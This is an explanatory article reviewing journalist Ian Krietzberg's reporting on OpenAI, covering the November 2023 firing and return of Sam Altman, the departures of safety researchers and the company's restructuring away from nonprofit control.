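# Ian Krietzberg's reporting on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the November 2023 board crisis

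## Who is Ian Krietzberg, and what kind of OpenAI coverage has he produced?

Ian Krietzberg is an American technology journalist who covers artificial intelligence for Puck, a subscription newsletter company. Since 2023 he has written often about OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In that time, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Several founders and safety researchers left, and the company changed the unusual legal structure it had used since 2019. Krietzberg covered these events in three successive jobs that called for different kinds of writing.

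### Career

Krietzberg started writing professionally in high school and later edited The Signal, the student newspaper of the College of New Jersey. He worked for CNBC, the local news site Patch and others before joining the financial news site TheStreet in April 2023. Roush describes his beat there in *Tech reporter Krietzberg departs TheStreet for new opportunity* as AI companies, safety, regulation and ethics, with Elon Musk's companies as an offshoot. Covering Musk's companies was useful background for covering OpenAI, which Musk helped to found and later sued.

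By May 2024 Krietzberg was editor-in-chief of The Deep View, a free daily newsletter about AI, where he also hosted an interview podcast. He left in May 2025, and others have written the newsletter since. Puck announced his arrival on 3 June 2025, and his newsletter there, The Hidden Layer, began in July. Roush (2025) reports in *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence* that it comes out twice a week.

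On his portfolio site, Krietzberg describes himself as "devoted to sussing out what's real in a world of synthetic hype". *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism* (Roush, 2026) excerpts an interview in which he explains how he does this. When a company announces something, he asks whether there is evidence for it, and "the conversation can start and stop there." He often consults academics who have worked on the same questions for decades. He does not use AI tools for his own drafting or reading, citing "paranoid trust issues" with anything that stands between him and a primary source.

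That test works well for claims about what a new model can do, because someone can usually check them by running the model. It is harder to apply to a boardroom dispute, where most of the evidence is testimony from people with a stake in the outcome.

His stated interests have shifted somewhat as he has changed jobs. At The Deep View, Krietzberg put ethics, safety and regulation first in a long list of subjects, and investors near the end. His current biography starts with the investment cycle that sustains AI companies and the geopolitics behind the technology's spread. The change may simply reflect that Puck's readers pay for business coverage.

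### Three formats

The standard format at TheStreet was the daily news article, which reports one event quickly and attributes each claim to a named person or document. This format is good for establishing who said what and when, but it leaves little space for the writer's own verdict or for connecting an event to one from the year before.

The Deep View was a free daily email newsletter, funded by advertising and billed as a five-minute read. By May 2024 it claimed more than 200,000 readers. A typical issue had a few short news items, sponsored text, links to other outlets, one longer piece and a reader poll. Krietzberg signed the issues and wrote in the first person, so he could give his opinion of the news openly and return to a theme day after day. But the short format left little room for documentary evidence, and much of the material came from other newsrooms.

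Axios' *Puck poaches Leigh Ann Caldwell from Washington Post* (2025) describes Puck as a business built on attracting star journalists with a better commercial deal than they would get elsewhere. Puck announced Krietzberg as a "partner" as well as a correspondent. Its paying members get personal emails from the writers, the full archive and, in some cases, private conference calls. Puck advertises "the expert sourcing and candid insights of a practitioner" on his author page, *Ian Krietzberg*. He now writes two issues a week instead of five, which leaves more time for calls to sources. But fewer people can read and check work written for paying members, and a reporter who depends on access has some reason to stay on speaking terms with the people he covers.

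### Reporting, summary and opinion

Each item needs to be sorted separately by kind of evidence, because these formats can mix several kinds. A single issue of The Deep View could contain an interview Krietzberg had conducted, a summary of someone else's scoop, and an argument of his own.

Krietzberg's interview with Gary Marcus, which he announced on 12 August 2025, is a clear example of his original reporting on OpenAI. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the claims companies make for language models. The interview was about the "fallout" from GPT-5, which OpenAI had released days earlier. Krietzberg gathered the material himself, but one critic's opinion is weaker evidence about GPT-5 than a test of the model would be.

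Krietzberg's item on OpenAI in The Deep View's *OpenAI's Superalignment team implodes; safety research wasn't a priority*, sent on Monday 20 May 2024, is a summary that required no sources of his own. OpenAI had formed the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, had just resigned and explained why in public posts. The item quotes two passages from those posts, notes that OpenAI then dissolved the team, and mentions reports that an agreement tied to their equity kept former employees from criticising the company. A link further down leads to Vox's story on that agreement. The item ends with a poll, "Do you trust OpenAI?" The same email includes an interview about jobs and regulation with Kian Katanforoosh, who helped create Stanford's deep learning course.

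*The strange story of OpenAI and Sam Altman*, an essay published on 2 October 2024, is the best example of Krietzberg's opinion writing. He writes that the story "is about power", not science or the betterment of mankind. The essay covers Altman's career and nine years of OpenAI's history, using public statements, company posts and earlier press reports, and ends with a call for regulation. Most of the facts were already in print, but Krietzberg chose which to include and added his own judgement.

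In the essay, he introduces OpenAI's loss of founders and safety researchers with "As we've reported". For the Leike resignation, at least, that earlier reporting summarized Leike's own posts and other outlets' work. The departures were real, but the newsletter's two mentions of them are not two independent confirmations.

### The OpenAI pieces by date

The Deep View's *Archive* lists a date and byline for every issue. Some weekend issues, such as "Want to become an AI consultant?", are credited to the newsletter instead of Krietzberg. The table lists the main OpenAI pieces under his name and the Puck work about OpenAI or Altman. It begins after his months at TheStreet, during which Altman was fired.

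| Date | Piece | Outlet | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team implodes | The Deep View | Full text |
| 29 May 2024 | What even is AGI, anyway? | The Deep View | Headline |
| 30 May 2024 | More media companies are bowing to OpenAI | The Deep View | Headline |
| 4 June 2024 | Sam Altman says AI will create the need for a new "social contract" | The Deep View | Headline |
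| 23 July 2024 | The results of Sam Altman's expansive UBI study are in | The Deep View | Headline |
| 25 July 2024 | OpenAI is on track to lose $5 billion this year | The Deep View | Headline |
| 7 August 2024 | OpenAI goes through another massive leadership shake-up | The Deep View | Headline |
| 2 October 2024 | The strange story of OpenAI and Sam Altman | The Deep View | Full text |
| 11 October 2024 | OpenAI's long, costly road to profitability | The Deep View | Headline |
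| 21 October 2024 | OpenAI's bargaining chip | The Deep View | Headline |
| 25 October 2024 | Former OpenAI researcher says the "world is not ready" for AGI | The Deep View | Headline |
| 30 October 2024 | EPIC calls on FTC to investigate OpenAI | The Deep View | Headline |
| 12 November 2024 | OpenAI, others dealing with "diminishing returns" in current architecture | The Deep View | Headline |
| 2 January 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI have AGI figured out ... sort of | The Deep View | Headline |
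| 2 April 2025 | OpenAI raises record $40 billion — don't call it a bubble | The Deep View | Headline |
| 11 April 2025 | OpenAI is fed up with Musk; files countersuit | The Deep View | Headline |
| 16 April 2025 | Sam Altman's copyright defense is that GenAI is basically human | The Deep View | Headline |
| 17 April 2025 | OpenAI releases "smartest and most capable models to date" | The Deep View | Headline |
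| Summer 2025 | Altman in the Iron Mask | Puck | Headline |
| 12 August 2025 | Interview with Gary Marcus on GPT-5 | Puck | Krietzberg's post |
| September 2025 | Sam Altman's Legal Turing Test | Puck | Headline |
| 14 November 2025 | A.I. Goes Nuclear! | Puck | Headline and summary |

Krietzberg writes repeatedly about OpenAI's finances, Altman's pronouncements and the meaning of AGI. A few of the headlines express an opinion. The 23 July 2024 headline, on a study of universal basic income (regular cash payments with no conditions), calls the results "Another dose of AI hype", which shows Krietzberg's attitude to the study but not the reasons for it. The Puck titles are mostly wordplay and convey less.

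### How OpenAI worked in November 2023

Much of Krietzberg's writing on OpenAI is about who controlled it, and that arrangement was unusual enough to need explaining step by step.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Musk among its founders. A charity has no shareholders. Its directors must use its money and powers for its stated purpose, and nobody can sue them for failing to make a profit. In a post from its first year, which Krietzberg quotes, OpenAI said it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders."

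OpenAI's purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits humanity. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, unlike a system that only plays chess or transcribes speech. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives the simplest definition, a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence, but explains that intelligence is hard to define or quantify. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks AI researchers are often "overconfident" when they talk about measuring it in machines. OpenAI's 2018 charter avoids some of this difficulty with an economic test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The test does not require a machine to understand anything or to think as people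 do. People can still disagree about how much work counts as "most" and who decides.

Musk thought that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year. He wanted to merge it with his car company, Tesla, and to have full control, and he left in 2018 when he got neither. Donations could not cover OpenAI's computing costs. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, said at the time that OpenAI had raised as much as it could as a pure nonprofit.

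In 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial arm, a capped-profit company that could take investors' money and give staff a financial stake. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. OpenAI reasoned that a company that built AGI might earn almost without limit, and that the public should get most of the money. The cap does very little in less extreme cases, since hardly any investment ever returns 100 times the original stake. In practice, the main restraint on the company was that the charity's board remained in charge of it.

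Microsoft became the first big investor soon afterwards and had invested about $13 billion by the time of Krietzberg's essay. In return, it received rights to a share of profits and to OpenAI's technology, but no seat on the nonprofit board. The technology rights excluded AGI, and the board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it, so a great deal of money depended on a vague definition.

*Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) called OpenAI a $29 billion startup, but in November 2023 its investors could not elect or remove the directors the way shareholders in an ordinary company can. The directors owed their duty to the mission. They could dismiss the chief executive without consulting the investors, even if this destroyed most of the company's value, provided they believed it served the charity's purpose.

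Some people who worked there came to doubt that this meant much. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* quotes a declaration by Todor Markov, a former employee, who said the charter had served as "a smokescreen" and provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. Markov was opposing the later restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October 2025, and he wrote with knowledge of the events of 2023. The board had complete power on paper, but the company's computing and most of its money came from Microsoft, and its employees held stakes that would be worth little if the business failed. The board could not give orders to Microsoft or stop the staff from leaving.

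## How did he account for Altman's firing and the departures that followed?

Both of those limits mattered within days of the board firing Altman. In his October 2024 essay, Krietzberg treats the episode as a contest for power that the nonprofit lost. He was covering AI for TheStreet that week, but his articles from those days are hard to find now, so his account has to come from the essay, which covers Altman's firing and return in a single sentence and leaves out most of what happened.

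### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. In a public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, as Robison reported that afternoon. Brockman resigned within hours. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did, according to TheWrap's *More Than 500 OpenAI Employees Call for Company Board to Resign*.

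Fortune (2023) reported that by Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return, and nobody outside the board seemed to know what he had done. The Decoder's *OpenAI ousts CEO Sam Altman, Greg Brockman quits* (2023) summarises a memo that Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, sent to staff after speaking to the directors. Lightcap wrote that the decision came from a communication problem between Altman and the board and had nothing to do with OpenAI's finances, business, security or privacy practices.

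On Sunday, Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman while talks continued at OpenAI's offices. Altman, who was not allowed into one tense meeting about his future, texted her to ask if things looked "directionally good or bad". She answered, "Directionally very bad." The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* calls the exchange the most viral exhibit of the 2026 trial. Late on Sunday night, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, according to *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023).

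Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, according to DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft*. The same day, most of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter in which they called on the directors to resign and said they might follow Altman to Microsoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm every signature. One signer, the researcher Noam Brown, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern." Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

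On Tuesday night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* lists the new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Krietzberg writes in his essay that the board was "replaced", though D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to Fortune (2023), so the crisis gave it access to board meetings from which it had previously been excluded.

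### The case that it was about power

Krietzberg draws on two statements in his account of the firing. In one, from May 2024, Toner blamed Altman's "long-standing patterns of behavior" for limiting the board's ability to uphold OpenAI's mission. Krietzberg credits the words to her alone, but they appear to come from an article in The Economist that she wrote with McCauley, which Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) describes, so two of the four directors who fired Altman endorsed them.

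The other is a remark of Altman's: "The board can fire me and that's important." Krietzberg says Altman made it "shortly before" the crisis, but it came about five months earlier, in a June 2023 interview at a Bloomberg technology conference, when no dispute with the board was public. It was a general assurance about how OpenAI worked, and Altman probably did not have a particular fight in mind. Sutskever may have heard it differently. He testified in 2026 that by November 2023 he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

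The remark still supports Krietzberg's argument, because the board's power turned out to be largely formal. Altman more or less agreed in an early 2024 podcast interview, which Musk's lawyers played in court. He said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called this a "governance failure", The Ringer reports.

The essay leaves out a more literal struggle for control. The New York Times reported during the crisis that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board over an academic paper she had co-written, which he thought criticised OpenAI. The directors had been deadlocked over whom to appoint to empty seats. If Toner had left, Altman and Brockman would have needed only Sutskever's vote for a majority of the five remaining directors, enough to choose new ones. With her still there, the three outside directors also needed his vote to remove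 Altman, which gave them four of six.

I would not infer from this that the directors acted mainly to keep their seats, because their complaints about Altman started well before the dispute over Toner's paper, and some concern specific events.

### The directors' complaints

Toner gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (The Deep Dive, *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter*). She also said that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By the end, all four directors had concluded that they could not believe what he told them (Fortune, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was*, 2024).

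Some of these examples are more serious than others. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and did not expect it to become famous, so failing to warn the board is easier to excuse than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has said that Altman had no financial interest in the startup fund. The point about safety processes is more serious. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, which describes one case. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three features of GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

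More evidence came out in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation based partly on memos Sutskever had written for the board in 2023. According to Tech Brew, one memo opens with a list of behaviours that Sutskever said Altman showed in "a consistent pattern", starting with "Lying". The investigation also drew on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic. Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who wrote the investigation, calling the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Most of the documents record what colleagues believed about Altman, so "alleged" is an important qualification.

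A month later, several of those colleagues testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit:

- Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. His main document ran to 52 pages, and he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, the radio station WEVE reported.
- Murati, in recorded testimony, said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).
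- Toner said there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- McCauley said the board was hearing that other people had begun "copying" Altman's dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reports her account of the days after the firing, when directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup."

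The four witnesses' agreement is persuasive, but they are not independent sources. Toner and McCauley were outsiders who relied heavily on what executives told them. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in his 52-page document came from Murati. Much of the case therefore comes from Sutskever and Murati, who both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI.

The New York Times reported that Murati had complained to the board about Altman before the firing, which she denied (Fortune, 2024). After the firing, she served as interim chief executive and quickly took Altman's side. Her 2026 testimony is consistent with the reports that she had serious doubts about him in 2023, whoever started the conversation with the board.

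But Sutskever wrote his memos before he had a rival company to promote, and he had a lot to lose by writing them. He later backed Altman's return, but he testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, and he stood by the memo's description of Altman. I think the claim that Altman misled people he worked with is well supported. It is harder to say whether he did so deliberately each time.

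### Altman's side of it

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that a "breakdown in trust" had led to the firing, that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board along with three new directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, summed up the result as "finding no wrongdoing anywhere."

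The review is consistent with Lightcap's memo on the main point. The Deep Dive reports that Taylor responded to Toner's interview by saying the old board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security" or on the pace of development. In a 2023 post quoted by Fortune (2023), Toner had similarly written that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". These statements count against a popular story that cautious directors fired Altman for moving too fast.

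But the review has a large weakness. According to Tech Brew, it produced no written report, so outsiders have only OpenAI's summary. The lawyers also answered to a board formed under the deal that brought Altman back. The finding "did not mandate removal" is modest too, because a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

At the trial, Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and criticised the way the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Mendocino Voice reported that he disputed the accounts of four witnesses who said he had lied or misled people. He told The New Yorker that some people want a leader who is absolutely sure of what they think and never changes, in a field that changes very quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally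 gets an explanation* quotes this as his explanation for shifting commitments. It is a fair answer to the charge that he changed his mind about, for example, how cautiously to release models, but it does not address Murati's complaint that he told two people opposite things.

Nearly everyone agrees that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him, but they disagree about whether he deserved it. Safety was indirectly involved, because a board that has to decide whether a powerful system is safe to release depends on the chief executive for most of its information. A false statement about safety approvals is therefore a problem of both candour and safety. McCauley testified that directors doubted their ability to oversee the company just as "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher".

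Krietzberg's essay came out about seven months after WilmerHale's review but doesn't mention it or include any explanation from Altman. Later evidence supports his account better than his own selection of evidence did, since the memos and testimony broadly match what Toner said. "Power" still describes how the crisis ended better than why it began. Altman won because the staff and Microsoft could take the company elsewhere, whether or not the board's complaints were true.

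### Founders and safety researchers

Krietzberg writes that OpenAI has "bled both founders and safety researchers at a high rate" since the firing. His claim about founders needs some qualification. OpenAI had eleven co-founders, counting Altman and Musk, and five of them had left for good by the end of 2018. Three more left between the firing and the essay: Andrej Karpathy in February 2024, Sutskever in May and John Schulman in August. Karpathy, who had left once before and come back, said nothing in particular had prompted his departure. Brockman was on leave when the essay appeared and returned a month later.

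The claim about safety researchers is better supported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. That is one former employee's estimate, but losing nearly half the group within months is a high rate of departure. The table lists the reasons that the best-known leavers, and some lesser-known ones, gave publicly. In the table, "alignment" means making AI systems do what people intend.

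| Person and role | Left | Reason given | Cited safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | February 2024 | Thought OpenAI put products ahead of safety, and compared it to the builders of the Titanic | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the arrival of AGI | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist | May 2024 | A personally meaningful project; said he expected OpenAI to build safe AGI | No |
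| Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | Safety had taken second place to "shiny products" | Yes |
| John Schulman, co-founder | August 2024 | To work on alignment at Anthropic; said OpenAI had supported such work | Not as a complaint |
| Mira Murati, chief technology officer | September 2024 | Time for "my own exploration" | No |
| Miles Brundage, senior adviser on readiness for AGI | October 2024 | Freedom to publish and independence; said neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI | Partly |
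| Lilian Weng, vice-president for research and safety | November 2024 | Wanted something new after seven years | No |
| Rosie Campbell, policy researcher | November 2024 | Saw no place for her safety work after OpenAI closed Brundage's team | Yes |
| Steven Adler, safety researcher | November 2024 | Later said the pace of AI development terrified him | Yes, about the whole field |

The people who complained about safety were mostly researchers, while the most senior people generally gave personal reasons for leaving. But until late May 2024, the exit agreement that The Deep View had mentioned put leavers' equity at risk if they criticised OpenAI. Sutskever left before OpenAI dropped that threat, and his polite farewell is hard to reconcile with his later testimony about Altman and safe AGI. Murati left after the threat had gone and was still much gentler in public than under oath. A polite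 farewell post is therefore weak evidence that someone was content, though it doesn't follow that everyone who left politely had a hidden complaint about safety.

Murati's departure surprised Altman. In a note to staff quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he would not "pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt". Two senior research managers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced their own departures the same day, according to Tech.co's *Former OpenAI CEO Quits in Latest Blow to ChatGPT Giant*. Neither cited safety concerns as a reason, and Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

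### The Superalignment team's computing

Leike's complaint can be compared with reported figures for the Superalignment team's computing power. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised it 20% of its existing computing resources over four years, Fortune (2024) noted when Leike and Sutskever left. The team actually got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to the New Yorker's investigation, Tech Brew reports.

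OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in mid-2023, and the smaller figure may be a share of a later, larger total. But for growth alone to reduce 20% to 2%, OpenAI's computing power would have had to increase tenfold in the ten months the team existed. The promise also ran for four years, so OpenAI could have meant to deliver most of it later, but it closed the team within the first year.

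In his first reply to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Within two weeks the company announced a Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described the committee as having the same charge as the team Altman had just dismantled. That comparison is a little generous to the committee, because Superalignment was a research group trying to solve a technical problem, and a committee that reviews a company's safety decisions does not replace it. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it independent of management.

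By 2026 his answer had changed. When The New Yorker asked about the safety researchers who had left, he said in effect that his outlook did not fit with much of traditional AI safety. He added that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. This answer is at least candid, and it makes the departures sound like a disagreement over what safety work should be. It does not explain why OpenAI promised the team so much computing power.

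Senior people have continued to leave in 2026, but often for reasons unrelated to this dispute. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's second-ranking executive, stepped down because a chronic illness had worsened, and will remain a part-time adviser. Critics and former employees quoted by TechCentral.ie blame the wider management turnover on a "pressure cooker" culture of rapid hiring and firing.

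## What did he argue about OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control?

In September 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep only a minority stake. Krietzberg wrote his October essay in response. He expected the nonprofit to lose any real power over the business, completing a process that began with Altman's return in 2023.

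### The essay's argument

Krietzberg starts with Altman's career before OpenAI. Altman dropped out of Stanford, raised about $30 million for a social networking app called Loopt, and sold it in 2012 for $43 million after it failed to take off. Two years later he took over Y Combinator, the investment firm that had backed Loopt. Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, said in 2016 that "Sam is extremely good at becoming powerful." Krietzberg thus presents OpenAI as the next stage in Altman's rise before giving any evidence of how the company behaved.

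Krietzberg then reviews OpenAI's history and concludes: "It is a business. Nothing more." In 2015 the founders promised to serve everyone. The need for money led OpenAI to take on investors, and by 2024 finding more of them had become "a core focus". The nonprofit board tried to use its power in 2023 and lost within days. When he wrote the essay, the company was preparing to take that power away.

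He supports this with a comment from Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher. Wainwright said the nonprofit existed so that OpenAI would do the right thing when the stakes were high, and that abandoning it showed the promise had meant nothing. He warned people not to trust OpenAI "when it promises to do the right thing later".

Krietzberg also compares OpenAI with earlier internet companies. He borrows the term "surveillance capitalism" from Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, who uses it for the business of turning people's private experience into data without asking them and selling predictions of what they will do. Google once had the motto "don't be evil", but its industry made money by collecting personal data. Krietzberg thinks OpenAI's good intentions similarly gave way to financial incentives. He adds that AI makes surveillance capitalism worse,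 because it needs huge amounts of data and makes it easier to watch people.

The comparison is useful as a warning about incentives but describes OpenAI less well. Krietzberg gives no example of OpenAI selling behavioural data, and in 2024 the company earned most of its revenue from subscriptions and fees for using its models. Google also never had a charity's board in charge of it, which is the most important difference between the two cases if such a board can restrain a company.

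Krietzberg then says that losing the nonprofit would in one sense be "a good thing", because OpenAI had often used its charitable mission as a "shield" against criticism. Without it, people could judge OpenAI as they would any company that sells a risky product for profit, and they would see that they could not rely on its goodwill. He ends by calling for "clear governance and regulation" to make companies' incentives serve the public, but does not say which rules he wants or who should enforce them.

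The problem with this argument is that OpenAI's nonprofit status had legal consequences, however the company used it in public. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Ordinary companies have no such overseer, so ending the pretence of nonprofit control would have removed one of the few existing forms of outside control. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing the plan on 9 October 2024, a week after the essay came out, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

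### The founding story and the court record

The essay's clearest factual error is about Musk's donations. Krietzberg writes that Musk gave OpenAI an initial $100 million of a promised $1 billion. In a January 2026 ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's lawsuit against the company, put his donations at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. OpenAI (2024) said it had raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, and Fortune (2025) put his contribution at around $45 million. Krietzberg's figure is more than twice any of these.

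Krietzberg also overstates the role of Musk's departure when he writes that OpenAI needed a new source of funding once it had lost Musk's millions. The founders were already worried in 2017 that AGI would cost more than donors could supply, and discussed several for-profit structures while Musk was still there. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018 but kept paying for the office until September 2020.

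Other evidence in the ruling supports Krietzberg's argument. In 2017, Altman and Brockman both assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if three months later they were turning OpenAI into a "b-corp", a type of for-profit company, "then it was a lie". After setting up the capped-profit company in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it. In February 2022, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit "from formal control".

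Those plans came 21 months before the board fired Altman, so OpenAI's leaders were thinking about ending the nonprofit's control well before the crisis. Krietzberg, however, presents the proposed restructuring as the sequel to the board's defeat. The defeat may have made ending that control easier.

### From the first plan to the final deal

For about seven months, Krietzberg's forecast looked right. In December 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

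OpenAI argued that its existing structure could not attract enough money. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by late 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares and that its structure did not let the board consider investors' interests directly. Miles Brundage, who had left the company two months earlier, saw "red flags" in the plan to change that structure. He worried that a well-funded charity on the side would give the corporation too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

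When OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, it said in its filing that the restructuring simply served the mission. In *OpenAI is fed up with Musk; files countersuit*, Krietzberg called the restructuring "an adjustment of control". He noted that OpenAI would get the full $40 billion from its latest funding round only if it converted by the end of the year, and that the board would lose the power it had used to fire Altman. This argument is stronger than the essay's because Krietzberg identifies a specific power, who would lose it and who was paying for the change.

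Twenty-four days later, OpenAI (2025) changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. It had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It would still remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman told staff that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not when there were many AGI companies. Jennings's office gave the two attorneys general more of the credit, saying that OpenAI changed course after their "engagement and prompting".

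In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the corporation, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also got a warrant that will give it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

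The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares let the Foundation appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its own rights.

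Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners against the original plan, compares the three arrangements:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and removes directors; approves safety decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
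| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond its general powers |

Krietzberg was right about the minority stake but wrong, at least on paper, about the loss of power. The Foundation can no longer fire Altman directly, but it can replace the directors who can. A July 2026 commentary in Fortune treats this power as a serious matter for investors and urges the US securities regulator to delay OpenAI's planned share sale, or set conditions on it, until the company has fully disclosed the risks of nonprofit control.

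### Did the charity get a good deal?

OpenAI's board chair, Taylor, says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives", and that its stake will grow as the company does. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would receive most of its share only after investors reached their caps.

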